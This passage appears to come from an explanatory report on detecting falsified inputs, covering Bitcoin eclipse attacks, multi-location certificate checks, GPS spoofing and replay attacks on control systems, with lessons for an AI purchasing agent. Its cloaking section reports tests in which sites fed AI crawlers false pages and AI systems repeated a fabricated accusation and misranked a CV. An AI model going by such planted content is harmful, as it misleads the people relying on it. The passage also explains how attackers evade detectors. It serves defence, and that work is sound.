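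An attacker with some mining power can keep the gaps between blocks shorter, so the defence also times runs of several blocks. A payment with six confirmations involves seven blocks, which normally take about 70 minutes. The three alarms for seven blocks are at 190, 275 and 350 minutes. An attacker with 5% of the mining power needs 1,400 minutes on average and finishes before the last alarm about once in 450 attempts. An attacker with 20% finishes before the last alarm 55% of the time and before the first one 9% of the time. Alangot and colleagues give the 20% attacker lower chances, 23% and 1.7%, but their figures correspond to eight blocks mined at the slow 12-minute rate, which makes the defence look stronger than it is.

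The attacker can set a block's timestamp to any time, so the client has to record when blocks arrive using its own clock, which must not get its time from the attacker. A bigger weakness is that the test detects only missing blocks. An attacker who forwards every genuine block on schedule and withholds only the victim's outgoing payments will never set off the alarm.

### Comparing views with strangers

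Someone whose Bitcoin wallet is eclipsed can usually still browse the web and read email. Alangot and colleagues built a second detector that uses this web traffic. Whenever the user's browser contacts a participating web server, the client adds its recent block headers to the request. The server compares them with the strongest chain it has received from any visitor, keeps the stronger of the two, and sends back what the client lacks. The server doesn't need its own Bitcoin connection, because its visitors keep it up to date. If the client receives a chain with more work than its own, its peers have been withholding blocks.

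In the passive version, the client waits until its user happens to visit a participating server. Alangot and colleagues used 72 hours of firewall logs from a university with 2,511 users to calculate how long after a random moment each user next contacted one of a given group of popular servers. The averages for the different groups ranged from 0.79 to 1.13 hours, which explains why they give the average time to detection as less than an hour in one place and more than an hour in another. "About an hour" is a fair summary. The averages exclude stretches of eight hours or more without contact, after which the client warns its user. Nine popular servers were enough for an average of 0.94 hours, but no company had agreed to run the scheme, so these figures assume that some would.

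In the active version, the client remembers which servers took part and contacts several of them before the user checks a balance. Detection is then almost immediate if at least one of those servers is up to date. In the university data, 25 participating users were enough to keep the busiest servers less than an hour out of date on average, and all 2,511 would have kept them within seven minutes.

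### Why one honest peer is enough, and when it isn't

Suppose an attacker with a tenth of the mining power has eclipsed a wallet for a day. The false chain has grown by about 14 blocks and the honest one by about 130. Fifty peers send the wallet the false chain, and one unfamiliar web server sends the honest one. The wallet adds up the work in each chain, regardless of how many peers sent it, and switches to the honest one. It doesn't matter who runs the server or whether they are trustworthy, because nobody without most of the network's mining power could have made the stronger chain.

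The computer is in a far better position than the plant operator in the previous section, who could recover the true state only if fewer than half the sensors were giving false readings. It needs just one honest source, however many false ones it hears from, so a Sybil attack is pointless as long as one gets through. But this works only because the computer can easily tell which chain is truer. Proof of work makes that possible because a false chain takes a lot of computation to produce, while comparing chains takes very little.

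Most information has nothing like this. If nine customers praise the valve supplier and one says the valves never came, the agent knows that someone is lying or mistaken. But the complaint took no more work to write than the praise, so a rival firm could have invented it. Some cryptocurrencies lack this property too. Ethereum dropped proof of work in September 2022, and participants now vote with coins they have deposited. People who have since withdrawn their coins could sign a false history with almost no work, so a node that has been offline for a long time needs a recent checkpoint from someone it trusts.

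### Other ways to get an outside view

Bitcoin Optech advises people to run their nodes on more than one network interface. According to cedarctic, a second internet connection from a different operator is probably one of the best defences against diverted routes, because the attacker then has to divert both. In the same discussion, another contributor, gmaxwell, suggests a satellite receiver, since the company Blockstream broadcasts the Bitcoin chain from space. The node's owner doesn't have to trust the broadcast much, because someone who forged the signal still couldn't forge the proof of work, and could at worst send old blocks or none.

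People who know the operators of some of their peers can also compare session IDs, the codes that both ends of an encrypted connection compute when they set it up. If an attacker runs a separate connection to each side, the codes differ. The operators have to compare them over another channel, such as a telephone call. A proposed protocol, Countersign, would automate the check and hide which connections use it, so an attacker impersonating nodes on a large scale would run into some that do. The check would not detect an attacker who only relays or cuts the encrypted traffic, though cut connections are themselves a clue.

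A node can also watch the routes its connections take. cedarctic traced the paths from six places on the internet to 350 Bitcoin nodes every four minutes for over a month, using traceroute, which lists the routers along a path. The paths hardly changed, so it is a warning sign if many of a node's connections suddenly start to run through the same operator. The attacker can falsify the part of the trace beyond its own equipment, but not the part before it, where the paths come together. Rapid turnover among incoming peers is another sign, because this attacker disconnects honest peers and takes their slots.

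These signs are promising, but cedarctic measured how stable routes are in normal times, not how often the alarm would catch a real attack. If all the victim's traffic already passes through one operator, an attacker who connects through that operator can tunnel the traffic onward and leave almost no trace in the list of operators. Traceroute also shows only the outward path, so checking the return path takes help from someone at the other end.

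An outside monitor may detect an eclipse attack that the victim can't. In *Eclipse Attack Detection on a Blockchain Network*, Gupta, Krishnamurthy and Sadler (2024) describe a monitor that records which nodes are connected to each other over time. Honest nodes choose their peers roughly at random, while an attacker's nodes concentrate their connections on the victim. The method looks for the moment when the average pattern of connections, or its variability, changes, and the operator can set the rate of false alarms. The researchers tested it only on simulated networks, and it requires a monitor that can see the whole network and still get a warning to the victim.

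### Checking a website from several places

When a browser or an AI agent opens a site over HTTPS, it checks the site's certificate, a statement signed by a company called a certificate authority that a certain key belongs to a certain domain. Because of this check, a fraudster who controls the agent's internet connection can't serve a convincing forgery of the government's company register without a false certificate for the register's domain, though they can still block the register.

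Before a certificate authority issues a certificate, it has to check whether the applicant controls the domain. It often does this by giving the applicant a random value to place on the site and then looking for it there. An attacker who diverts the authority's own traffic can supply the value in place of the real site. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) cites attackers who used diverted routes to get false certificates and then impersonated real websites. The Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, voted without opposition to make authorities check from several places on the internet. According to CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the Forum's rules bind an authority only when makers of browsers and other software enforce them. Authorities still have a strong reason to comply, because few customers would buy certificates that browsers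 reject.

The *Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration* section of the rules has required authorities to repeat the check from at least two remote locations since 15 March 2025, though at first they could issue the certificate even if the results disagreed. Since 15 September 2025 they have had to refuse if too many locations fail to confirm the result. With two to five remote locations, one may fail to confirm. The minimum went up to three remote locations on 15 March 2026 and four on 15 June, and it goes up to five on 15 December.

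Suppose a false route has a 30% chance of capturing any given location, independently of the others. An attacker then has a 30% chance of fooling an authority that checks from one place. If the authority adds two remote locations and allows one of them to disagree, the attacker has to capture the main location and at least one of the two, which has a 15% chance of happening. If it adds five and still allows one to disagree, the attacker has to capture the main location and at least four of the five, and the chance falls to 0.9%.

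That sum assumes independence, and the rules are meant to make the assumption roughly true. The locations must be at least 500 km apart. They can't share a cache of looked-up addresses, since an attacker who corrupted the cache through one location would fool all the others. The locations that confirm the result must also lie in the service regions of at least two of the regional organisations that hand out internet addresses.

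In *Clarification on multiple RIR requirement for MPIC* (Bonjean, 2026), members of the Forum discuss what this last rule means. One member remembered it as requiring addresses from two different registries, which an auditor can easily check. Others replied that it concerns physical location. Amazon, for instance, uses addresses registered in the United States in data centres around the world, and each data centre connects through local operators. Henry Birge-Lee reported that his research had found enough variety of routes even within one cloud company, provided its data centres were spread out. The first member accepted this. Independence depends on the path the data take, and the name on the registration is a poor guide to that path.

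Checking from several places works only if the attacker hasn't diverted all the routes. An attacker can divert all of them by, for example, intercepting traffic right next to the website or announcing a smaller range of addresses that routers everywhere prefer. Every location then gets the same false answer.

### Pages that only AI crawlers see

A website can also deliberately show different pages to different visitors. AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI systems, usually identify themselves, so a site can send them a different page from the one people see. This is called cloaking, and people have long used it to manipulate search engines. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Great AI Manipulation* (2025) describes tests by researchers at SPLX, who built a website for an invented designer, Zerphina Quortane. Human visitors saw an ordinary portfolio, while AI crawlers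 received a page calling her a notorious saboteur of products. AI systems repeated the accusation. In another test, the researchers gave AI crawlers an improved version of an invented job applicant's CV. The AI ranked her first among the candidates, while people who read the ordinary version ranked her last.

Fetching such a page from five continents doesn't help if the agent identifies itself as an AI crawler each time, because it will get the same false page. The agent has to vary whatever the site uses to tell visitors apart. It could fetch the page through an ordinary browser on an ordinary connection, or ask its principal to open the page and read out one or two facts. It should compare only the facts that matter to the decision, since honest sites also vary their advertisements, language and prices, though they have much less reason to give people and AI crawlers different founding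 years.

The valve fraudster has no reason to do this. The fraudster owns the website, holds a valid certificate for it, and can show the same invented history to every visitor in every country, so none of these checks would catch the fraud.

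## How can a receiver tell that its satellite signals are forged?

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position and the time from faint radio signals, and most civilian signals carry no proof of who sent them. Spoofers, who forge these signals, have affected tens of thousands of civil flights since September 2023, so engineers now know a lot about how to detect forgeries. Comparing the signals with one another reveals little, because one transmitter can forge them all. Comparing them with a clock or a motion sensor works better, unless the aircraft has been using the same signals to correct that clock or sensor.

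### How a receiver finds its position

Each American GPS or European Galileo satellite transmits a repeating code and a message giving the time and the satellite's orbit. The receiver shifts its own copy of the code in time until it matches the incoming one, which shows when the signal arrived. It then multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite. A timing error of one nanosecond, a billionth of a second, changes the calculated distance by 30 cm.

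The receiver's clock is much less accurate than the satellites' atomic clocks, so every distance comes out too long or too short by the same amount. For satellite $i$, the measured distance is

$$\rho_i=\lVert x-s_i\rVert+cb+e_i,$$

where $x$ is the receiver's position, $s_i$ the satellite's, $c$ the speed of light, $b$ the receiver's clock error and $e_i$ the measurement error. Felux, Lenders and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Turbulence*, count four unknowns: three coordinates and the clock error. The receiver therefore needs at least four satellites, and it gets the exact time along with its position. Mobile phone networks use such receivers purely as clocks.

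GPS satellites orbit about 20,200 km up, and their signals reach the ground weaker than the background radio noise, so a transmitter on the ground can easily overpower them. An aircraft at cruising altitude may pick up such a transmitter from as far as 300 miles away.

### Sudden jumps and slow pulls

OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the work of 950 pilots, controllers and engineers, describes an effective way to take over an unprotected receiver. The spoofer first jams it with noise until it loses the real satellites. The spoofer then sends forged signals slightly louder than the noise, and these are the only signals the receiver can find. The aircraft's GPS position typically jumps by 60 to more than 200 nautical miles. (A nautical mile is 1.85 km, and distances in miles from here on are nautical.)

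No airliner can move 200 miles in a few seconds, so a receiver could in principle reject a position that jumps that far. But after a period of jamming, many receivers start searching for signals from scratch, with no recent position to compare with the new one.

A more careful attacker avoids the jump. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025) describes attackers who gradually strengthen their forged signals until the receiver follows them. If the forged signals initially match the receiver's true position, the receiver detects nothing unusual when it switches over, and the attacker can then slowly pull the position away. This takes much more skill, because the attacker has to know where the receiver is and track its movements.

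### Why integrity monitoring misses it

Aircraft receivers already run a consistency check called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). Like the power companies' check on their meters, it needs spare measurements, which here means more than four satellites. RAIM leaves out each satellite in turn and recalculates the position. If one satellite has a faulty clock, only the calculation that leaves it out fits well. According to Felux and colleagues, RAIM needs at least six satellites to find and exclude a faulty one.

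A spoofer chooses a false position $x'$ and a false clock error $b'$, and times each forged signal so that the receiver measures

$$\rho_i'=\lVert x'-s_i\rVert+cb'+e_i.$$

These measurements fit $x'$ and $b'$ exactly as well as authentic ones would fit the true values, so RAIM finds no inconsistency, whichever satellite it leaves out. The same thing happens in the thermometer example, where all the instruments are shifted together.

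RAIM can catch a spoofer who forges only one or two of the signals the receiver uses, but it is unreliable once most of them are forged. Adding a second satellite system helps only for a while. OPSGROUP expects spoofers to cover extra systems and frequencies by changing a few settings.

### Signal strength and shape

Forged signals usually have to be stronger than the real ones. But receivers usually measure strength as the ratio of signal to noise, which may not show the difference. If a spoofer makes both a hundred times stronger, the ratio stays the same.

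The receiver's amplifier gives a better clue. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin et al., 2026) explains that automatic gain control reduces amplification when more radio energy comes in, so a sudden drop in gain reveals a nearby transmitter. Jamming causes the same drop, so the gain can't show whether the position is false. Phone makers also report gain on different scales. An attacker who raises the power slowly, and only as far as necessary, causes a smaller change.

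A receiver can also detect spoofing by comparing the incoming signal with its own copy of the satellite's code. While real and forged signals overlap, the copy may match at two different delays, or the peak of the match may be lopsided. Reflections from buildings cause similar distortions, so this check is weakest in cities. If the spoofer has buried the real signals in noise, the receiver won't find a second match.

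### Where the signals come from

Real satellites are spread across the sky, but a single spoofer sends all its forged signals from one direction, usually near the horizon. A receiver with several antennas can work out each signal's direction by comparing how it arrives at each antenna. The same equipment can block signals from the spoofer's direction, so it can recover the true position as well as raise an alarm.

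OPSGROUP's participants preferred this to every other hardware fix. They put the price at $10,000 to $100,000 per antenna, and the equipment is also subject to American export controls and may need safety certification. Liu and Papadimitratos note that reflections make the method less reliable in cities and that sophisticated attackers can imitate the expected directions.

As a cheap substitute, OPSGROUP suggests that crews put a handheld receiver low in the cockpit, where the aircraft's body blocks signals from near the horizon and the receiver picks up only satellites high overhead. In *Pilot, OEM Share Best Practices to Fight GPS Spoofing Attacks*, published by NBAA, the American business aviation association, Captain Daniel Galvin describes a flight on which the aircraft's GPS position jumped while an iPad fed by a handheld unit stayed on track. Galvin didn't know why the handheld was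 unaffected. Shielding by the aircraft is a likely reason, but a crew shouldn't count on it.

### Checking the time

Forged signals often carry the wrong time, sometimes by hours, and OPSGROUP advises flight crews to set a mechanical watch before departure. A watch will reveal an error of an hour, but a phone network needs much finer checks. Many base stations take turns sending and receiving on the same frequency, and they interfere with one another if their clocks differ by more than 1.5 microseconds. A master clock usually takes the time from satellites and passes it to many stations, so spoofing one receiver can disrupt them all.

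*GNSS Spoofing Detection in TDD Networks* (Sharma, Owens and Kiernan, 2026) proposes that TDD networks detect forged signals by monitoring how far their clocks drift. In its example, a drift of 50 nanoseconds triggers a warning and 200 nanoseconds triggers a critical alarm. If a spoofer pulls the clock by half a nanosecond per second, the warning comes after 100 seconds and the critical alarm in less than 7 minutes, while the drift takes 50 minutes to reach the network's limit. In simulations, the method detected more than 95% of attacks that pulled the clock faster than this, with false alarms below 1%, provided that the network itself added no more than 5 nanoseconds of timing noise.

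The spoofer can pull the clock more slowly. At a twentieth of a nanosecond per second, the clock takes more than eight hours to reach the limit. An unspoofed clock running fast by one part in 20 billion would drift at the same rate, so the monitor needs a very stable reference to tell spoofing from ordinary drift.

Sharma and colleagues also compare drift across stations. If all the stations served by one master clock drift together, the master clock is the likely cause. If only one drifts, its own equipment is probably faulty. But each station needs a reference to measure its drift against, and the proposal leaves the choice of reference to whoever builds the system. If the reference takes its time from the spoofed master clock, it will drift too, and the station won't detect the drift.

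A spoofer can also keep the time correct and falsify only the position, which defeats clock checks altogether.

### Checking against inertial sensors

An inertial unit measures an aircraft's acceleration and rotation. Starting from a known position, it adds up these movements to work out where the aircraft has gone, without receiving any signal. Small errors also add up, causing a typical drift of 2 nautical miles an hour, according to Dubois in *LITEF Develops Resilient Receiver Against GPS Jamming, Spoofing*.

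Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the satellite and inertial positions differ by more than this drift can explain. If the inertial position was correct $t$ hours ago, the tolerance is $2t$ miles. The table compares a sudden jump of 50 miles with a steady pull of 1 mile an hour, ignoring what the drift adds to the difference.

| Hours since the inertial position was correct | Tolerance | Difference after the jump | Difference under the slow pull |
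|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 mile | 50 miles | 0.5 miles |
| 1 | 2 miles | 50 miles | 1 mile |
| 5 | 10 miles | 50 miles | 5 miles |
| 10 | 20 miles | 50 miles | 10 miles |

Drift would take 25 hours to produce an error as large as the jump, so even a long period of jamming can't hide the jump. The slow pull never exceeds half the tolerance, so after ten hours the satellite position is 10 miles wrong and no alarm has sounded. Galvin says an error of even one mile is substantial on an approach to landing.

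Galvin worries most about half-mile shifts that recur about every ten minutes. A monitor that looks only for jumps of a mile or more will miss them, but one that tracks the total difference can catch them because they add up to 3 miles an hour, which exceeds the tolerance.

*Mitigating GPS Spoofing Threats with Honeywell GPS-Aided Inertial Systems* (2025) describes a commercial monitor of this kind. The monitor uses the inertial sensors to predict the distance to each satellite, then compares the measured distances with these predictions, leaving out one satellite at a time, as RAIM does. If some measurement is still far from its prediction whichever satellite is left out, more than one measurement must be wrong, and the monitor infers spoofing.

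In the company's simulations of straight and level flight, the monitor met a 99% standard for jumps of 0.3 miles. When the forged track suddenly changed speed, the monitor met the standard once the track and the aircraft differed by about 97 miles an hour, nearly a hundred times the speed of the slow pull in the table. When the forged track gradually accelerated away, the success rate was 93% in the hardest case tested. The unit uses small chip-based sensors. More accurate ones should detect slower pulls, but if a sensor drifts at all, a slow enough pull can still escape detection.

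Phones have inertial sensors too, and can estimate their position from Wi-Fi and mobile networks. Liu and Papadimitratos combined these sources, and at a low rate of false alarms their method detected up to three times as many attacks as the methods they compared it with. They assumed that the attacker forges only satellite signals, so they didn't test it against an attacker who also controls the local Wi-Fi and mobile signals.

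### Signed signals

Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) lets a receiver verify who wrote the satellites' messages. The satellites send each message with a tag computed from the message and a secret key. A little later they publish the key, and the receiver uses it to recompute the tag and check that it matches. Each new key must also match the earlier ones in a chain, so a forger can't substitute a different key. A forger can't use a published key to forge new messages either, because the receiver by then expects tags made with a later key.

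*From Testing to Operations*, from the EU's space programme agency (EUSPA), dates the start of Galileo's OSNMA service to 24 July 2025. Airliners gain little from it so far, because their receivers rely on GPS alone. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA*, future versions of the service will also authenticate GPS messages.

OSNMA authenticates messages but not their arrival times, which the receiver uses to calculate its position. As *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026) explains, an attacker can retransmit genuine messages with altered signal timing. The receiver then calculates a false position even though the authentication tags are still correct.

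The simplest kind of forgery is *meaconing*, which the European Space Agency's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026) describes as capturing real satellite signals and rebroadcasting them nearby. The victim's receiver then calculates the position of the antenna that captured the signals. Relaying the signals from 30 km away also delays them by about 100 microseconds. A good independent clock would reveal this delay, but a receiver that sets its clock by the satellites would set it late by the same amount and fail to detect the delay.

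OSNMA also needs the receiver's clock to be roughly correct, because a receiver with the wrong time can't tell whether a key is still secret. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) shows that an attacker who first shifts the receiver's clock can later get it to accept recorded signals.

A second Galileo service is meant to protect the arrival times. It encrypts the code the receiver uses to measure distance, so a forger can't generate that code in advance. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) reports that on 16 September 2026 receivers in Norway and the Netherlands found their positions with encrypted signals from five satellites. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* gives 2026 as the target for encrypting this signal across the whole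 constellation. A relay can still pass on the encrypted signals unchanged, but only with a delay.

Authentication doesn't prevent jamming. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026), from a foundation that campaigns for resilient navigation, reports a Finnish finding that strong jamming degrades OSNMA, Galileo's authentication service. If a receiver falls back on unsigned signals whenever it can't read the authentication tags, an attacker can use jamming to remove the protection.

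### When the backup copies the error

An inertial unit can serve as a check on satellite signals only if its own position doesn't depend on them. Inertial units drift, so many newer aircraft use "hybrid" units, common since about 2010, that correct the drift with GPS. Hybrid units are more accurate in normal flight, but forged signals can corrupt their position too.

Suppose a simplified hybrid unit closes one-fifth of the gap between its own position and the GPS position every minute. A spoofer pulls the GPS position away at 10 miles an hour, or one-sixth of a mile per minute. If $d_n$ is the gap in miles just before the $n$th correction, then, ignoring drift,

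$$d_{n+1}=0.8\,d_n+\tfrac16.$$

The gap between the GPS and hybrid positions grows until it levels off at about 0.83 miles. After three hours, the GPS position is 30 miles wrong and the hybrid position is almost as wrong. An uncorrected unit would disagree with GPS by about 30 miles, five times what three hours of drift could explain.

A monitor should compare the GPS position with one that GPS hasn't corrected. OPSGROUP says that hybrid units also calculate a purely inertial position, which drifts but isn't affected by spoofing. Even a purely inertial unit needs a correct starting position, so crews at airports where GPS is being spoofed have to enter it by hand and make sure the unit doesn't pick up the GPS position instead.

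Speed of detection matters for the same reason. Dubois reports that one hybrid system detects a one-mile jump in position within three to six seconds, but by then the false data has already entered the system. LITEF, which makes the system, plans to add software that removes the false data.

Forged signals can also make an aircraft discard accurate evidence. The flight computer can find its position from radio beacons on the ground, whose locations it keeps in a database. If forged GPS signals put the aircraft 200 miles from its true position, the computer may reject the beacons that are actually nearby because it calculates that they are too far away to receive. Some flight computers also use whichever source reports the highest accuracy, and a spoofed GPS receiver can report very high accuracy.

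A single instrument that isn't corrected using satellite signals can make a large difference. Romano, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the Effects of Detected GNSS Spoofing Patterns on an Aircraft*, fed false circular and polygonal tracks to a simulated F-16 on autopilot. The aircraft crashed only in runs where it took its heading from the forged signals. With an independent heading, it went off course but didn't crash. The simulation had no cross-checks between sensors, so real aircraft should cope better than the simulated one did in the runs where it crashed.

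An AI agent's notes can become contaminated in the same way. If the purchasing agent updates its notes on a supplier after every search, and the fraudster changes the supplier's history a little at a time, the notes will always nearly match the latest results. A saved copy helps only if later searches can't overwrite it.

### When everything looks normal again

A receiver may carry false data out of the spoofed area. OPSGROUP describes a case where an aircraft is using satellites 1 to 10 when it comes within range of a spoofer imitating satellites 13 to 20. The receiver stores false orbits for those eight, with timestamps hours in the future. When the aircraft leaves the area, the receiver picks up satellites 1 to 10 again, and its position and time are correct.

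An hour or more later, some of those satellites set and the real satellites 13 to 20 rise. The receiver picks up their genuine signals but doesn't replace the false orbits it has stored, because their timestamps make them look newer. It now combines correct timings with false orbits. RAIM can discard one bad satellite, but soon most of them are bad, and the position gets steadily worse. A partial restart doesn't help because it leaves the stored orbits in place.

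OPSGROUP thinks this may have happened to a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024. After an early encounter with spoofing, its recorded track was erratic for the rest of the flight, with jagged jumps that neither a working receiver nor a drifting inertial unit would produce. The explanation fits the track but is unproven. Lasting damage of some kind is well documented, however. Felux and colleagues examined 397 transatlantic flights that had encountered spoofing over the Black Sea in summer 2024, and 10% were still reporting severely reduced navigation performance when they reached the ocean.

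Experts disagree about how far to trust a receiver that seems to have recovered. OPSGROUP says only a full reset guarantees recovery. Simon Innocent of Honeywell, which makes such receivers, told NBAA that older units can stay stuck until someone switches them off and on, but the company doesn't see the problem in modern ones. Galvin's company avoids GPS after any spoofing until the crew has confirmed that the aircraft's systems are no longer affected, which is sensible while receivers vary so much.

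OPSGROUP suggests that a receiver that has lost its satellite signals should reject new ones if their times and orbits differ greatly from those in memory. But if the memory already holds false data from the spoofer, the same rule would make the receiver reject the real signals.

### How common spoofing is

OPSGROUP counted about 300 spoofed flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 a day that August. Felux and colleagues found that the number had fallen below 500 by late 2024, mainly because spoofing eased in the Middle East and around the Black Sea, where traffic is heavy.

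NBAA's *3 Emerging Technologies to Outsmart Aircraft GPS Spoofing/Jamming* cites airline industry data showing that reports of spoofing rose 193% from 2024 to 2025, while reports of jamming rose 67%. Romano and colleagues also found more spoofing events in more places in 2025, but a smaller share of total flying time was affected. Events can increase while affected flying time falls, because a new spoofer in Myanmar may reach fewer aircraft than one near Israel did before it stopped transmitting. Crews may also have become more likely to report spoofing.

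The problem continued into 2026. Sharma and colleagues note that in March Europe's aviation safety and air traffic agencies published a joint plan against satellite interference, and in September ESA described interference as a daily occurrence in many regions.

Nearly all of this spoofing comes from military units trying to stop drones and guided weapons, and airliners fly through it by accident. OPSGROUP found no case of anyone deliberately targeting a civil aircraft. The spoofers therefore don't try to match an airliner's position, speed or clock, which makes them easier to detect. Checks that catch them may not catch someone trying to steer a particular aircraft off course.

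### What outsiders can see

Aircraft broadcast their position about twice a second over a system called ADS-B, and most take that position straight from GPS. A spoofed aircraft therefore broadcasts its false position to anyone listening. The broadcast includes a reliability rating for the position, but PNT Labs' *GNSS Spoofing Detection in Aviation using ADS-B Data* (2026) explains that the rating often stays normal because it comes from the receiver that has accepted the forged signals.

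An aircraft's reported movements are more revealing. Spoofed aircraft appear to leap hundreds of miles, or to circle at cruising altitude at 60 knots, far too slowly for an airliner to stay in the air. Several aircraft may report the same position at once. Felux and colleagues combined the positions that aircraft broadcast, as picked up by more than 7,000 volunteer receivers on the ground. To avoid false alarms, they counted a false location only if several aircraft reported it.

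They could also estimate where a spoofer was by combining data from many aircraft, which no single crew could have done from its own instruments. Aircraft at similar heights should come within a spoofer's range at about the same distance, so their last true positions should lie roughly on a circle around it. They fitted a circle to 284 such positions from spoofing over the Baltic region in December 2024. Its centre was in the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad and its radius was 220 km.

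This method can't detect an attack on one aircraft, because it discards false locations that only one aircraft reports. The company Aireon avoids that problem by measuring the aircraft's position independently. Several of its satellites receive the same broadcast, and the differences in arrival time show where it came from, whatever position it contains. Aireon flags the aircraft if the measured and broadcast positions differ by more than about 3 miles.

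PNT Labs describes an aircraft over Myanmar in July 2025 that broadcast a position more than 3,000 miles away, in airspace managed from Melbourne. In August 2024, the reported position of another aircraft approaching Lima twice shifted into line with a parallel runway that was not in use. Aireon's check flagged both aircraft, but Aireon supplied the data and sells the service, and successful cases don't show how often the check misses an attack. A half-mile error of the sort Galvin fears would be too small to trigger it.

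Some airlines compare the clock times their aircraft report with the true time, and message the crew when the two differ. But forged signals can also disable the text link between pilots and air traffic controllers, because some of these systems reject messages when the aircraft's clock is wrong. Controllers can still locate the aircraft by radar and tell the crew its position by voice radio, which doesn't depend on the clock.

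## Can an agent expose false inputs by testing them?

The malicious software Stuxnet attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and one version hid the attack by showing operators old readings. Operators who only watch their instruments can't reliably catch this, but they do much better if they secretly disturb the plant and check that the readings respond. An AI agent can test its sources similarly, although a capable adversary can pass many of the tests.

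### Old readings on the screens

The plant enriched uranium gas in fast-spinning centrifuges, which can break if the pressure gets too high. According to Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the attack software recorded the sensor values for 21 seconds and played them back in a loop, so the control-room screens and any automatic alarms received normal values. Meanwhile it closed valves so that gas could flow into the centrifuges but not out. Separate pressure controllers should then have opened exhaust valves. Langner thinks the software prevented this by changing the controllers' calibration so that any pressure registered as normal.

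Langner found that Stuxnet's better-known attack, on the centrifuges' speed, only suspended the normal control program and did not use the recording trick that many accounts attribute to it. Suspending the program would have left the last speeds showing on any screen. Staff could have heard the attack, because it slowed the rotors from 63,000 turns a minute to 120, but they may have been wearing ear protection. It is unclear how much damage either attack did.

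Engineers call this use of old, genuine readings a *replay attack*. In an abstract for a seminar at the research centre TRUST, Bruno Sinopoli compares it to intruders recording security video and playing it back during a break-in.

### Why watching is not enough

Recorded readings fool even a monitor that tracks the plant over time, because they came from the real plant and followed one another naturally. The only irregularity is the switch from live readings to the recording. *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* (Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues) explains that in many systems the effect of this switch fades until the monitor is no more likely to raise an alarm during a replay than without one. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (Naha, Teixeira and colleagues, 2020) points out that the attacker doesn't need to understand the plant.

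A program that compared each minute's readings with the previous minute's could have detected a 21-second loop, because measurement noise almost never repeats exactly. An attacker with a longer recording would avoid this check.

### Adding a secret signal

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a remedy in 2009, now known as physical watermarking. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) developed it. The operator adds small, secret random changes to the commands sent to the plant. Live readings respond to these changes, whereas recorded readings reflect the changes made on an earlier day.

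Take the simplest possible plant, which returns whatever command it receives plus some noise:

$$y_k=u_k+w_k.$$

Here $y_k$ is the reading at step $k$ and $w_k$ is noise with variance 1. The ordinary command is zero, so $u_k$ consists only of the secret signal, which also has variance 1. The operator knows $u_k$ and subtracts it from the reading to get the residual, $r_k=y_k-u_k$. If the reading is live, only the noise remains, and the residual has variance 1. A replayed reading contains an old signal $u'_k$ and old noise $w'_k$, so

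$$r_k=u'_k+w'_k-u_k,$$

and the variance is $1+1+1=3$.

The operator squares fifty residuals and takes the average, which is usually between 0.8 and 1.2 for live readings and between 2.4 and 3.6 for replayed ones. If the operator raises the alarm whenever the average exceeds 1.65, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.3% and the chance of missing a replay is about 0.4%. Without the secret signal, both averages would be about 1, so the test couldn't tell replayed readings from live ones.

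*An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) uses a stronger test that also accounts for the size of the readings. For this plant, its formula gives an average log-likelihood ratio of $1-\tfrac12\ln 2$, or about 0.65, per replayed reading, so each one typically multiplies the odds of a replay by about 1.9. An operator who initially puts the chance of a replay at 1 in 10,000 needs about 14 readings to reach even odds.

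### What the signal costs

The secret signal also disturbs the plant. In the example, it doubles the variance of the plant's output from 1 to 2. A weaker signal disturbs the plant less, but the operator then needs many more readings to reach the same error rates with the simple test.

| Variance of the secret signal | Added variance in the output | Residual variance under replay | Readings needed |
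|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 | about 125 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.2 | about 1,800 |

The stronger test would cut the last figure to roughly 300. Engineers usually measure the harm by combining the squared errors in the plant's state with the squared control effort. Weerakkody and colleagues demonstrated a watermark that raised this measure by 30% on four simulated water tanks.

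Attacks are rare, so an operator can save money by testing only some of the time. In *Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2022) set two thresholds for the estimated probability of an attack. They add the watermark when the estimate passes the lower threshold and raise the alarm when it passes the higher one. They assume that an attack could begin at any step, so even if the readings give no evidence either way, the estimate rises until it prompts a test.

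*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) tested watermarking on a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target while avoiding a person's moving arm. The attacker replaced the live camera images with recorded ones. Without a watermark, the detector caught none of 30 replays. With one, it caught 29 of 30, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds, but it also raised a false alarm in 6 of 30 runs without an attack. An alarm was therefore only about five times as likely during a replay as during a run without an attack. If attackers interfered with one run in a hundred, only about 5% of alarms would come from real attacks.

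That is still enough to justify a minor precaution, such as stopping the arm. In a separate test with replays, the arm came within 3 cm of the person in 20 of 30 runs. It never came that close when the detector could stop it.

### When the attacker can work out the right answer

Suppose an attacker pushes the simple plant off course by adding 5 to its command. The true reading becomes $u_k+5+w_k$. The attacker intercepts it, subtracts 5 and passes on $u_k+w_k$, which still contains the correct response to the secret signal. The attacker has to know that the push raises the reading by exactly 5, but doesn't have to know the signal.

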